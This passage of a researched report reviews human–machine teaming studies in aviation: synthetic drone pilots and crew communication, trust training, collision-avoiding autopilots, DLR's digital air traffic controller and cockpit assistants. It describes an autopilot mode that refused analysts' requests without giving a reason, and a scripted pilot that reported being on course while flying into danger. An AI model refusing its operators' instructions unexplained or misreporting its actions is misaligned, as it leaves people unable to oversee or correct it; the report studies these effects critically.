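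The researchers' instructions probably explain part of this. The model acting as pilot couldn't handle the full range of ordinary chat, so the navigator and photographer received templates for writing to it. The navigator was supposed to put a waypoint's name, type, limits and radius into one message, in full sentences. According to the guide, the pilot was unlikely to recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". People who write this way have fewer updates to send later, and they may not bother asking a question that the pilot might misread.

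Demir, McNeese and Cooke offer a broader explanation they call entrainment, in which one member's habits of communication gradually spread to the others, so a passive pilot makes the whole crew more passive. The model could communicate and had information about its own needs, but it lacked timely information about what its teammates needed. The navigator and photographer could still write freely to each other, but the crew settled into a rigid pattern.

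To measure this rigidity, the researchers recorded which members sent a message in each minute and calculated how often the same sequences recurred. In three example crews, the share of repeated patterns was 34% with a novice as pilot, 47% with the experimenter and 52% with the model. Some of the repetition in the model's crew was silence from all three members. The researchers argue that crews do best between chaos and rigidity, and the crew with the best pilot, the experimenter, does fall in the middle. But it differs from the crew with the worst pilot, the model, by only five percentage points, so these examples illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it.

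Telling people that a crewmate is synthetic can also change their behaviour, even when the crewmate is human. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, every pilot was human, but the researchers told the other members of half the crews that their pilot was a computer. The two groups' average team scores were almost identical (256 and 259). Those told that the pilot was a computer rated it as a better team member and were keener to work with it again. According to Demir, McNeese and Cooke, they also planned less and were less efficient at the targets. Most of them later said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question was leading. Some of the changes in the main experiment may therefore have come from what people expected of a machine.

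### Why the best pilot was human

A trained human experimenter flew the drone in the best crews, so the experiment can't show that a machine that volunteers information would do equally well. The experimenter was also a better pilot than the model and could understand any message. Either advantage could have raised the team score even if well-timed information made no difference.

But the experimenter's communication followed a script that required only knowledge of the task, such as who needs the altitude and when. The experimenter did not have to work out what a particular photographer was thinking. A machine could follow similar rules without having to infer intent, the requirement that made the Pilot's Associate so difficult to build. In a task this regular, much of what looks like anticipation between colleagues may come from knowing each other's jobs.

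Another limitation is that the participants were young, mostly strangers to one another, and recruited from a university. Professional crews have shared routines, which might help them resist a passive pilot's influence. But they might also depend on those routines so heavily that a silent member does more damage. An experiment with students can't show which is true.

### A scripted pilot that never pushed

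For a later experiment with 30 crews, the group replaced the cognitive model with a trained researcher who pretended to be an AI. This method, called Wizard of Oz, lets researchers produce the same machine errors in every crew. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues report in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* that the scripted pilot answered questions about its role but never volunteered information during the missions.

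The first mission ran normally. The next four included equipment failures, such as a photographer's display that lost its flight data, and pilot failures, such as applying an altitude to the wrong target. In the last mission, the pilot flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. The two human members rated their trust in each teammate after the first and fifth missions.

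According to the paper's abstract, the humans pushed more information to each other and trusted each other more during failures, while they pushed less to the AI and trusted it less. The detailed results support only part of this. Trust in the AI did fall, but the navigator pushed more information to the AI during the failures than before, and more than any member pushed to anyone else. The amount the photographer pushed to the AI did not change significantly. According to the discussion, trust between the humans tended to rise, but in one of the detailed comparisons the navigator trusted the photographer less during failures.

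Bhatti and colleagues hoped that anticipatory pushing could serve as a measure of trust. They define trust in a teammate as the expectation that teammates will share information that others are going to need. Counting pushed messages would let researchers track trust from minute to minute without stopping the mission for a questionnaire.

The study's data are a problem for the idea that people volunteer more information to teammates they trust, because the navigator sent the AI more unrequested information while trust in it was falling. The simplest explanation is that the AI pilot needed the route and the navigator had it. People may also send more information to a colleague they distrust. An experienced nurse gives a nervous trainee more unrequested instructions than she gives a trusted colleague, so counting those instructions would wrongly suggest that she trusts the trainee more.

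The study also couldn't test whether people trust a machine more when it pushes information to them, because this pilot never did. Trust could have fallen because the pilot volunteered nothing, or because it made serious mistakes and sent false messages. The failures always came after the normal mission, so practice may explain some of the extra pushing. Bhatti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether pushing information raises trust or the reverse.

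### Forty seconds' difference in training

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of preparing people to work with the scripted pilot, apparently using the same 30 crews. Ten crews received ordinary training. For another ten, the pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending or requesting information about a target during the single practice mission. In the five missions that followed, the pilot behaved the same way with every crew.

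The crews that had practised with the quicker pilot later volunteered more information for each question they asked. They were also significantly more efficient at the targets than the crews with ordinary training, and they overcame more of the pilot's failures. They did no better with equipment failures. These usually required crews to get information by an unusual route, such as asking for the altitude from a colleague who didn't normally supply it, and the crews had only practised using the normal route faster.

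This is the best evidence from Arizona that a machine volunteering information can improve a crew, because here a supposed AI followed the script and the benefit lasted after it became passive again. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the training slides also encouraged these crews to share essential information. The slides may have caused some of the improvement that Johnson and colleagues attribute to the pilot's example.

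### Repairing trust and managing it

The other ten crews received training meant to calibrate their trust. The training slides said the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher suggested resending the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. Lowering expectations like this, before anything serious goes wrong, is called trust dampening.

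The warning worked on one measure. When asked whether they had trusted the pilot, the warned crews gave similar answers after the first and last missions, and at the end they reported more trust than the other crews. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant difference. The warning also didn't help crews overcome the pilot's failures. The crews that had practised with the quicker pilot handled the pilot's failures better than the crews with ordinary training, although they ended up trusting it less.

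One reason is that only the pilot could steer the drone, so when the pilot failed, the other participants could only keep sending messages or give up. Calibrated trust is most useful to people who can choose between relying on a machine and doing the job another way, such as an anaesthetist who can check the patient when an alarm seems wrong.

After a failure, the machine might try to repair trust by admitting the mistake, explaining it or stating what will change. If the drone pilot had used the wrong altitude, for example, it could send the message "I applied the limit for F-area to H-area. I have corrected it. Please check my next altitude." This gives the crew a reason to trust the pilot again and a way to test whether they should. A general apology might restore just as much trust without making the pilot any more reliable, which would leave the crew's trust less well calibrated. A reassuring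 message can also be part of an attack, as it was in the simulated hijacking.

Active trust management would make these adjustments continuously. The machine would estimate whether a person relies on it too much or too little, then change what it displays. In 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested a version of this with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The drone's automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather, and participants could inspect by hand instead. When the software detected that someone was relying on the drone too much, it gave a simple cue to reconsider, which significantly improved calibration.

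The method suits a task with a clear choice between manual and automatic work, because the choice shows how much the person relies on the machine. The Arizona crews had no such choice, and the number of pushed messages would have been a misleading substitute. A system that took the navigator's extra messages as a sign of growing trust might have started warning against overtrust just as trust was falling.

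### An autopilot that avoids danger by itself

*Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) reports on a machine that a person could redirect at any time, whereas the machine in the Arizona crews held the controls throughout. Twenty-eight people aged 19 to 35 sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and acted as intelligence analysts off a coast. They had to classify ships while an automated pilot flew a search pattern. Some ships could damage the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

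In one mode, the autopilot only followed its pattern, and the analyst had to send it around enemy ships by clicking a different point on the map. In the other, it planned its own path around them. The analyst could still choose a new destination, and the autopilot would avoid the ships on the way.

The avoidance relies on a control barrier function, a formula that is positive while the aircraft is out of a ship's range and falls to zero at the edge. One version subtracts the square of the weapons' range, R, from the square of the aircraft's distance from the ship, d:

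h = d² − R²

The software then limits how fast h may shrink, in the simplest version to a constant, k, times h. For an aircraft approaching a stationary ship, this limits the closing speed to k × h ÷ 2d. Suppose the weapons reach 3 km and k is 0.1 per second. At 5 km from the ship, h is 16 and the aircraft may close at up to 160 metres per second. At 4 km the limit is about 88 metres per second, and at 3 km it is zero. The aircraft can stay within the limit without stopping by turning so that less of its speed is directed at the ship. The software picks the command closest to its original plan among those that satisfy this rule for every ship.

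With few ships around, the analysts took almost no damage in either mode. With more and faster ships, they took much less damage when the autopilot avoided the ships itself, although the missions lasted longer. Their scores also varied less. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the middle half of analysts in the busy scenario fell within a range of 0.163 when they had to intervene and 0.057 when the autopilot avoided the ships.

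The analysts' situation awareness seemed to be worse when the autopilot was responsible for avoiding the ships. After each flight they answered one question about the scene. In the busy scenario, 44.4% passed when the autopilot was responsible, compared with 70.3% when they were. This would fit Bainbridge's warning about people who only monitor, but the comparison is shaky because the example questions that Agbeyibor and colleagues list differ between the two modes. One was how many red targets appeared, and the other was which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. The second may be harder.

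Avoidance could also fail without warning. When weapon ranges overlapped or ships closed in from several sides, sometimes no command satisfied every rule, and the autopilot flew on into danger. Some participants didn't notice in time to reroute it, and those who experienced such a failure said they trusted the system less afterwards. Even the autopilot of flight 447 sounded an alarm when it disconnected. This autopilot could have given a warning without any model of the analyst, since the software could detect that its calculation had no solution.

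The avoidance mode is situation prediction. It models the ships and the aircraft's path but not the analyst, so it couldn't detect that an analyst had stopped watching. As a next step, the researchers propose using physiological sensors to estimate how engaged the analyst is and adjusting the aircraft's speed and flying style to match.

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, apparently uses the same experiment and adds two more modes. In the "Collaborative" mode, the analyst could only request a new destination, and the autopilot sometimes refused without giving a reason. This mode frustrated people the most. In the other new mode, the analyst could ask for a better search pattern and then accept or reject what the autopilot proposed. This mode produced the best situation awareness in the busy scenario, perhaps because people had to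 look at the map to judge the proposal.

### What a language model would change

Much of the Arizona pilot's difficulty was with language, and that problem has largely gone away. A current language model can understand "haere" from context and would not need messages in a set format. But none of these experiments used a language model, and there seems to be no published repeat of the drone task with one as the pilot.

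Better language skills would not necessarily improve a machine's timing. In the simulated office scenarios described earlier, the usefulness of an agent's work correlated only weakly with whether it chose a good moment. A fluent drone pilot could also send too many messages. If it reported every change in speed, the photographer would have to open and read each message while adjusting the camera, and might be late in reading the one about the next target.

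A good repeat of the experiment would use the same language model and flying software in every crew and vary only what the pilot volunteers. One version of the pilot would only answer questions, another would send each teammate the information required for the next step, and a third would report everything. This design could separate the effect of timing from those of flying skill and comprehension, which the original experiment couldn't do. With experienced drone crews, it could also show whether professionals pick up a passive pilot's habits, as the students seemed to.

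### Teammate, tool or working animal

Researchers disagree about whether to call such machines teammates. Klein and colleagues set out the requirements for a machine to be a "team player" in 2004, though they doubted that any could fully meet them. Cooke's group goes further and treats the machine as a member with its own role. In their theory of interactive team cognition, a team's thinking lies more in the exchanges between members than in what each member knows. On this view, researchers should study the whole crew, because a machine that performs well alone may still disrupt those exchanges.

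The US National Academies' 2022 report also describes people and machines as teams, but does not treat them as equals. Cooke and her co-author Nathan McNeese both sat on the committee, so the report is not entirely independent support for her view.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wrote *Human-Centered AI* (2022), prefers to think of machines as powerful tools under human control. He argues that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what machines do differently, such as sensing things that people can't. He also argues that the word blurs responsibility, because a machine can't answer for a crash the way a colleague can. In his view, people can keep control even when a machine is highly automated. A digital camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can change the settings.

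A 2026 proposal describes people as the handlers of AI systems. The word suggests someone who works with a search dog. The handler has learned what the dog can detect, how it signals a find and when it is too tired to be reliable, but doesn't expect it to understand the whole operation. The dog volunteers information that the handler couldn't get alone, and the handler remains responsible for what happens next. Bhatti and colleagues already allow for a similar relationship by including dogs as well as machines in their definition of a team.

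The Arizona results support Cooke's claim about method. Only a test with a full crew could reveal that the model's score would drop by almost 300 points with human partners, or that the people would exchange less information. But engineers could test a tool in the same way, and measure how it changes the way people communicate, without anyone regarding it as a colleague.

The flight simulator results partly support Shneiderman's position. Participants were generally satisfied with what the autopilot contributed, but most did not find it cooperative or easy to interact with. Two had expected a highly intelligent partner and read intentions into its movements, which is the kind of misunderstanding Shneiderman warns about. Frustration was highest in the mode in which the autopilot could refuse a request. But human control helps little when people lack the information or time to use it. Being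 able to override the autopilot did not protect analysts who did not know it was failing, and the mode that left avoidance entirely to them led to the most damage when they were busy.

The participants' role was closest to a handler's. They learned a restricted way of addressing the pilot, and some were warned about its weaknesses. The warnings steadied their trust on one measure but didn't improve their results, so a handler evidently needs more than a list of faults. Practising with a pilot that exchanged information promptly helped more. It gave people experience of working well with the machine, just as handlers and dogs train by working together.

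The three views differ most over whether a machine may refuse an instruction, which a colleague may do but a tool normally should not. A guide dog learns to disobey when its owner tells it to step into traffic, and Auto-GCAS similarly overrides a pilot's dive by pulling the aircraft up. People accept such refusals because they are rare and the reason is usually obvious within seconds. The autopilot in the "Collaborative" mode gave no reason, and its users could not find out whether it had prevented an accident or merely ignored their instruction.

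## Air traffic control: sharing a sector with a digital controller

The machine pilot in the Arizona drone crews controlled the only aircraft. A digital air traffic controller would instead control some of the aircraft in a sector and leave the rest to a person, so both would need to keep track at all times of who controls each aircraft.

Controllers divide the sky into sectors. In Europe, two people usually work each sector where aircraft cruise between airports. The radar controller instructs the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart, while the planner agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will cross the boundary. Cruising aircraft must normally stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers call a predicted breach of these limits a conflict, and much of their work is spotting conflicts several minutes ahead and changing an aircraft's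 course or height to prevent the breach. Europe is about 700 controllers short, as Böhm, Meier and colleagues note in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, and this shortage is the main reason for developing a digital controller.

### Conflict alerts and earlier forecasts

The short-term conflict alert is the controller's last automatic ground-based warning. The software projects every aircraft's position forward and calculates the distance between each pair. If a predicted distance falls below the minimum within a set time, an alarm goes off. Diedrich (2026), in *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, puts the alarm at about 90 to 120 seconds before the conflict. The controller must immediately assess the situation and step in if necessary.

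Two airliners flying straight at each other at the same height, each at 450 knots, close at 15 nautical miles a minute. They are therefore 35 miles apart two minutes before they breach the five-mile limit. In those two minutes the controller has to notice the alarm, choose a solution and radio the pilots, and the aircraft have to turn.

The conflict alert contains a short forecast, but it is still reactive assistance because a limit triggers it and it doesn't propose a solution. A basic version follows only the radar track, so it can go off after the controller has told a pilot to turn but before the aircraft responds. If controllers miss the conflict, a separate onboard system can tell the pilots to climb or descend.

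Other tools look roughly 2 to 20 minutes ahead. They give the controller time for a small change of course, but wind and climb rates make their forecasts less certain, so earlier warnings bring more false alarms, as with the blood pressure index. Some also propose a solution, whereas a digital controller itself sends the instruction to the aircraft.

### What the digital controller does

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed its Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) in LOKI, a project dated April 2022 to March 2026 (Bruder, 2024, *LOKI*). *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) describes four functions. DIRC can guide a flight through the sector, from accepting it at one boundary to passing it on at the other. It assesses whether one of its flights is heading into traffic too complex for it to handle safely. It also detects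 and resolves conflicts, and it alerts the human controller to events that need immediate action.

DIRC doesn't need approval for every action, which would put it near the "collaboration" level of the European regulator's scale. It anticipates mainly through situation prediction. None of the four functions infers intent, so DIRC might plan a climb through a height the controller was about to give to another flight.

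DLR has tried several ways of dividing the work. In one, the controller delegates individual aircraft to DIRC and can take any of them back immediately. In another, which Böhm and colleagues tested, DIRC handles everything above flight level 365, or about 36,500 feet. Participants liked the clear division but found a rigid boundary complicated in an emergency. A third possibility is to split control of a single aircraft, so that DIRC manages its course, for example, and the human controller manages its altitude. Some of Diedrich's participants thought this could reduce workload, but others found it confusing and preferred each aircraft to have one controller.

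DIRC sends its instructions as text over a data link, so it can't control aircraft that lack the equipment. Messages on today's link can take up to 90 seconds, which is about as much warning as the short-term alert gives. DIRC can therefore solve conflicts that it finds early, but a person with a radio has to handle the late, most urgent ones, much as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

### Following the machine's plan

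The human controller has to keep track of what DIRC is doing without checking all its work. In one design that Böhm and colleagues tested, electronic flight strips (short summaries of each flight) turn green when DIRC controls the aircraft and orange when a problem affects it. A box shows the planned action, with buttons to accept or decline it. The other design uses a second screen with a copy of the radar picture and a short explanation of the problem and the plan.

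Four controllers and six other experts tried prototypes of both designs. They looked at a still image of traffic, dealt with a request from the digital controller on the other display, and then looked back at the image, which had changed. The request took about 19 seconds with either design. Participants looked back and forth less with the second screen (1.2 times on average, against 2.9 with the strips) and rated it higher, but they noticed slightly fewer of the changes (63%, against 67%).

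A controller who spends 19 seconds on a question from DIRC may therefore miss something among the other aircraft. The size of this risk is unclear, because a still image has no moving aircraft to attract attention, and the detection rate varied widely with the kind of change. Participants wanted the information on the main radar display so they wouldn't have to look away.

### Handing an aircraft back

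When DIRC reaches its limits, for example in an emergency or a conflict it can't solve, it must return the aircraft to the human controller. In a student project at DLR, Diedrich asked eight participants to compare three designs for this handover in a conflict. In the simplest, DIRC warned the controller for five seconds and then handed over both aircraft. In the second, a countdown ran until the handover, and the controller could take each aircraft earlier with a click. In the third, DIRC also proposed a solution, which the controller could accept instead of taking over.

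Four participants ranked the design with the proposal first, and five ranked the five-second warning last. The countdown was useful but ambiguous, since a controller could read it as the time until the conflict instead of the handover. Diedrich recommends counting down to when the two aircraft will be closest, showing each aircraft's name beside the other, and handing over both together. If the controller does nothing, DIRC hands both aircraft over when the short-term alert begins.

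Diedrich also estimated how early the process should start, by adding average times from earlier studies.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Controller reacts to the alarm | 3.1 s |
| Controller decides | 2.0 s |
| Controller radios the aircraft | 10.85 s |
| Pilots respond and the aircraft completes the manoeuvre | 151.3 s |
| Reserve, so that all this ends before the short-term alert | 120 s |
| Total | 287.25 s |

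This is a reasonable first estimate, but manoeuvre time varies widely around the average (standard deviation 98 seconds) and depends on the instruction. The total falls to about 205 seconds with the average for a turn (69.3 seconds) and rises to about 312 seconds with the average for a change of height (176.1 seconds). The two-second decision time also applies only to a controller who already understands the traffic. A controller who has left these two aircraft to DIRC for ten minutes first has to find out where they are going and what instructions they have.

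The fallback's timing is also tight. If DIRC hands over only when the alert begins, the controller has 90 to 120 seconds, but the steps up to the end of an average manoeuvre take 167 seconds. This needn't lead to a collision, because aircraft can start moving apart well before they complete a manoeuvre, and a turn is quicker. But it leaves little time to recover from a slow pilot response or a misheard instruction.

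### What the simulations tested

DLR's most detailed published results come from a simulation in autumn 2023 that didn't include DIRC. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual pair of controllers with one controller who had six support tools. One tool put coloured rings around aircraft that needed attention, another automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict, and a third proposed conflict-free routes. The researchers found no negative effect on safety, workload, situation awareness or efficiency when traffic was at 80% of the sector's declared capacity (the most traffic it may accept).

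In Hunger and Materne's (2025) *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, twelve controllers worked both alone and in a pair, at two traffic levels. Their workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the two setups, but they took significantly longer to answer the rating prompts when they worked alone, which suggests they were busier than their ratings indicated. With only twelve people, a moderate increase in workload could also fail to reach statistical significance.

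The conditions were favourable too. Every simulated aircraft had a data link about as fast as speech, and the controllers faced no emergencies or other abnormal situations, which are when a second person matters most. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, while one controller was handling two workstations. Hunger and colleagues cite his high workload as one of the causes. The visual conflict alert was also out of service for maintenance.

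Engel and colleagues credit the 80% result to DIRC, but the trial's report describes only support tools. According to Böhm and colleagues, DLR introduced the digital controller partly because the large number of tools had created extra work. Partly on the basis of this trial, Engel and colleagues assume that DIRC can take over 35% of a controller's workload. Their estimate that it could save up to €560 million a year in European staff costs depends on that assumption.

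### A quarter more traffic, and a failure

DLR later tested the digital controller itself. Human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the maximum specified for a sector, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and handled the traffic "safely and efficiently".

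Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* describes the result as 25% above the sector's maximum workload, but DLR measured the increase in traffic. The difference matters because a digital partner is supposed to let traffic rise without raising the person's workload as much. "Up to" also means that 25% was the best result, not the average. Neither DLR announcement gives the number of controllers, their workload, the number of conflicts or what happened when DIRC failed. The result makes the idea credible under test conditions, but it can't justify raising a real sector's limit.

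If DIRC failed completely, the human controller would be left with more traffic than one person has been shown to handle. Suppose a sector has a declared capacity of 60 flights an hour and each flight spends 12 minutes in it. At 125% of capacity, 75 flights an hour pass through, so about 15 aircraft are in the sector at any moment. The 2023 trial is evidence that one person with working tools can handle 80% of capacity, or about ten aircraft. If the neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic as soon as DIRC fails, one aircraft leaves every 48 seconds and the number falls to ten in four minutes. If the support tools fail too, the safe number might be closer to six, since lone controllers today usually work with much less traffic. Reaching six would take about seven minutes. Both reductions would take longer in practice, because aircraft close to the boundary can't simply stop.

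Diedrich leaves open how to make up for the lost capacity after a complete failure. A sector could accept only as much traffic as the human controller can handle alone, but then DIRC would add no capacity. A second controller on standby would solve the problem but cancel much of the staff savings, unless one person could cover several sectors. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, suggest a backup that uses a different algorithm or data source. This would protect against many software faults but not against the loss of the data link that both systems would need.

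DIRC could also choose instructions that keep the aircraft apart for several minutes even if nobody does anything else. In the example, the separation would have to last at least until enough aircraft have left. This seems the most promising approach because it prepares for the failure, but it would probably rule out some tightly packed traffic and so reduce the 25%.

Partial failures are harder to judge. If DIRC can no longer manage altitudes, for example, it might still give useful advice on courses. Diedrich recommends that DIRC hand over all its aircraft to the human controller within 30 seconds, and that the controller keep the working functions as an assistant. Three participants doubted they could trust the rest of a system that had just partly failed. Their caution is sensible unless DIRC can show which data each remaining function depends on.

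### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A digital controller is little use if human controllers reject its plans. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving a conflict, which they call strategic conformance. For example, one controller might usually turn the trailing aircraft while another changes its altitude, and both solutions can be safe.

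Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested how 16 professional controllers respond to advice that matches their own style, using simulations that also varied the complexity of the traffic. The researchers recorded how each controller solved a conflict and later presented that same solution, disguised, as the machine's. Controllers accepted matching advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster, but they still rejected some of their own solutions.

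Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible reasons in a follow-up with 14 controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently on another day. They may judge a solution more harshly because they believe it comes from a machine. Or the display may present a familiar solution in an unfamiliar way.

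Each reason would call for a different remedy. If controllers are inconsistent, a machine that copies what they did last week will often be wrong about what they want now, however much data it has. If they distrust the source, experience with a reliable machine might help. If the display is the problem, designers should change the display, not the advice. Rejecting one's own solution isn't necessarily a mistake, because a conflict can have several good solutions and the controller may have thought of a better one.

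The effect of matching advice is also less certain than the first experiment suggests. In a study reported in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), nine trainees accepted matching solutions more often, by about as much as in earlier studies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine people are too few to rule out a real effect, and trainees may not yet have a settled style to match.

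### A partner that copies its user

Given these results, human controllers would probably be more accepting of a digital controller that learned their habits, and they would find its plans easier to follow. But it could also learn to overlook the same problems they do, and a second controller is valuable partly because they notice different things. Suppose a controller misses the problem in one flawed plan out of 20. If a partner misses problems equally often but independently, only one flawed plan in 400 would get past both. If the partner has learned to overlook the same things, as many as one in 20 could.

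The controller might also check a plan less carefully if it looks like their own, because it seems right at first glance. People accept such plans faster, which is an advantage only if the plans are safe. Pham and colleagues want AI to support controllers' preferences, but warn that controllers who rely on it too much may miss critical situations. Personal adaptation would also complicate relief during a shift, because the machine would either change its behaviour each time a new controller took over or keep a style that the new controller doesn't know.

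Software can copy a controller's style and still check independently for conflicts if designers separate the two functions. One part could look for conflicts without using data on the controller's habits and discard every unsafe solution. Another could then choose the safe solution the controller would probably prefer. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether controllers have calibrated trust in the software or are being careless, so a good experiment would include some unsafe advice, half of it in the controller's own style, and measure how much of each kind controllers catch.

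### Operational plans and the controllers' position

The European system closest to DIRC is ARGOS, which Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, is developing at its centre in Maastricht. The centre controls upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. Diedrich describes three modes. In the most limited, ARGOS shows conflicts and possible solutions. In the next, it also handles simple data-link traffic once the controller agrees. In the automatic mode, intended for quiet periods such as nights when every aircraft has a data link, it would control traffic without supervision.

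ARGOS's designers have partly addressed the failure problem. If an aircraft loses its data link or doesn't carry out an instruction within two minutes, the traffic should stay safe for a certain period while a controller takes over again. Starting at night also makes sense, because few aircraft would return to the controller at once. But night operation would add no capacity at the busiest times, when the staff shortage causes the most trouble.

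In the United States, en-route centres have long used software that predicts conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead and lets controllers try out a change before they issue it. Such software mainly automates information, not decisions or actions, in the terms of the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). An American controller may already run a sector alone, but typically only when traffic is light and steady.

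Controllers have helped to shape DIRC. The AI group of their international federation, IFATCA, was a partner in LOKI. In *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025) report that active German and Austrian controllers found the latest prototype more supportive and easier to use than earlier versions. The controllers were judging an interface, so their responses are not an endorsement of working alone.

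In an earlier DLR survey that Diedrich summarises, participants considered even two clicks too many for handing over an aircraft. They also said that DIRC must never return an aircraft without giving a reason and must be easy to override or switch off. Those who tested the interface for Böhm and colleagues didn't expect a digital controller to solve complex situations and preferred to handle these themselves. To keep that ability, they would need regular practice with a full sector, including the routine flights that DIRC would normally take.

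## Digital assistants tested with airline and military pilots

While DLR was developing its digital controller, it also tested an assistant for pilots called AIR-DA, the Airborne Digital Assistant. The avionics company Collins Aerospace built it with Boeing as part of JARVIS, a European research project led by Collins. JARVIS is also developing assistants for controllers and airport staff. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, AIR-DA is meant to reach level 4 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity, which means a prototype that works in the laboratory.

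### What AIR-DA monitors and offers

According to DLR (2025), AIR-DA tracks the pilot's radio conversation with air traffic control during taxiing and take-off, and helps with the instructions and clearances. In cruise it supports situation awareness and decision-making, and towards the end of the flight it helps prepare for the arrival and landing. It is also meant to help the pilot prevent errors and correct them quickly, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

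If a controller tells a pilot to stop before runway 27 and the pilot reads back a clearance to cross it, software that has transcribed both messages can detect the mismatch before the aircraft reaches the runway. It only has to compare the two messages, not infer what the pilot intends. Preparing an arrival is closer to anticipation. Every pilot needs the runway, the weather and the approach procedure at a fairly predictable point, so the software can have them ready. As with the Arizona drone crews, knowing the task can remove much of the need to infer intent.

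DLR's announcement doesn't specify when AIR-DA communicates unprompted, whether it may act without approval, or how a pilot refuses a suggestion. CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* quotes project coordinator Stefano Riverso as saying that the assistants "don't replace humans but collaborate with them", which doesn't answer these questions either.

*Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which JARVIS developers discussed options for how an assistant could help an operator. In one option, the operator would delegate a task with a simple command or by selecting a function. In another, the assistant would use workload data to decide when to offer help, which the operator could accept or decline. The developers thought delegation had to be almost effortless to be worthwhile.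 These ideas were for assistants in general, so AIR-DA may work differently.

### Twenty-one pilots in a simulator

DLR tested AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Each pilot faced three flight situations in a cockpit simulator, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements and recorded their strategic decisions about the rest of the flight. They also assessed workload and situation awareness, and afterwards asked the pilots how they had used the assistant and how much they trusted it.

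Trust ratings are opinions, and they can conflict with measured behaviour such as gaze and decisions, as happened when controllers worked alone in DLR's earlier simulation.

DLR published its announcement while the researchers were still evaluating the data, and CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives no results either. The two announcements show only that pilots flew with the assistant, not whether it helped them. CORDIS's list of the project's results, *Wyniki projektu*, now includes a validation report and a human performance report for "Solution #1", which is apparently AIR-DA.

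The study compares each pilot with himself or herself, which removes the effect of differences in skill between pilots. But a pilot who meets the same situation twice knows what is coming the second time. Changing the order can balance this on average, but it can't restore the surprise, which did so much damage on flight 447. With 21 pilots, the study would reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

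DLR has announced other cockpit trials in similarly general terms. In July 2025, DLR said initial results from 19 commercial pilots showed that a "teaming display" could provide valuable support. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes another project, DARWIN, in which a digital co-pilot went through simulated emergencies during real flights. A completed flight trial shows that the equipment works in the air, but it provides little evidence about whether the crew made better decisions.

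### "A clever tool delivering information"

The paper by Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues concludes that current levels of automation are insufficient for effective teaming between people and AI. This finding comes from 20 people who worked on the JARVIS assistants, including engineers, managers and human factors specialists, rather than from the pilots. The group discussed its difficulties for 25 minutes at a project meeting. The researchers sorted the group's 103 statements into 13 topics and compared these with the National Academies' 2022 report.

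The developers described their applications as "a clever tool delivering information", not yet members of a team. One asked whether they wanted an AI teammate at all or just a smart system. Their most frequent concern was how to design the interaction around the user (15 mentions), followed by trust (11). They wondered how to present information without overwhelming users, and what should happen when the system is wrong or stops working. Nobody raised team processes or team effectiveness, which the National Academies committee considered important.

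These opinions come from a short meeting, but they carry some weight because developers have little reason to understate what they are building. They also bear on the dispute between Cooke and Shneiderman about the word "teammate". The developers mostly described their assistants in Shneiderman's terms, as tools, and saw several steps between a tool and a teammate.

### Copilots that search the manual

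The AI "copilot" from Stanford University and the US Air Force is mainly a search tool that runs on an iPad. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) compares it to a highly advanced "Ctrl + F". A pilot who sees a warning light would normally leaf through checklists and manuals, but the assistant can return guidance within seconds.

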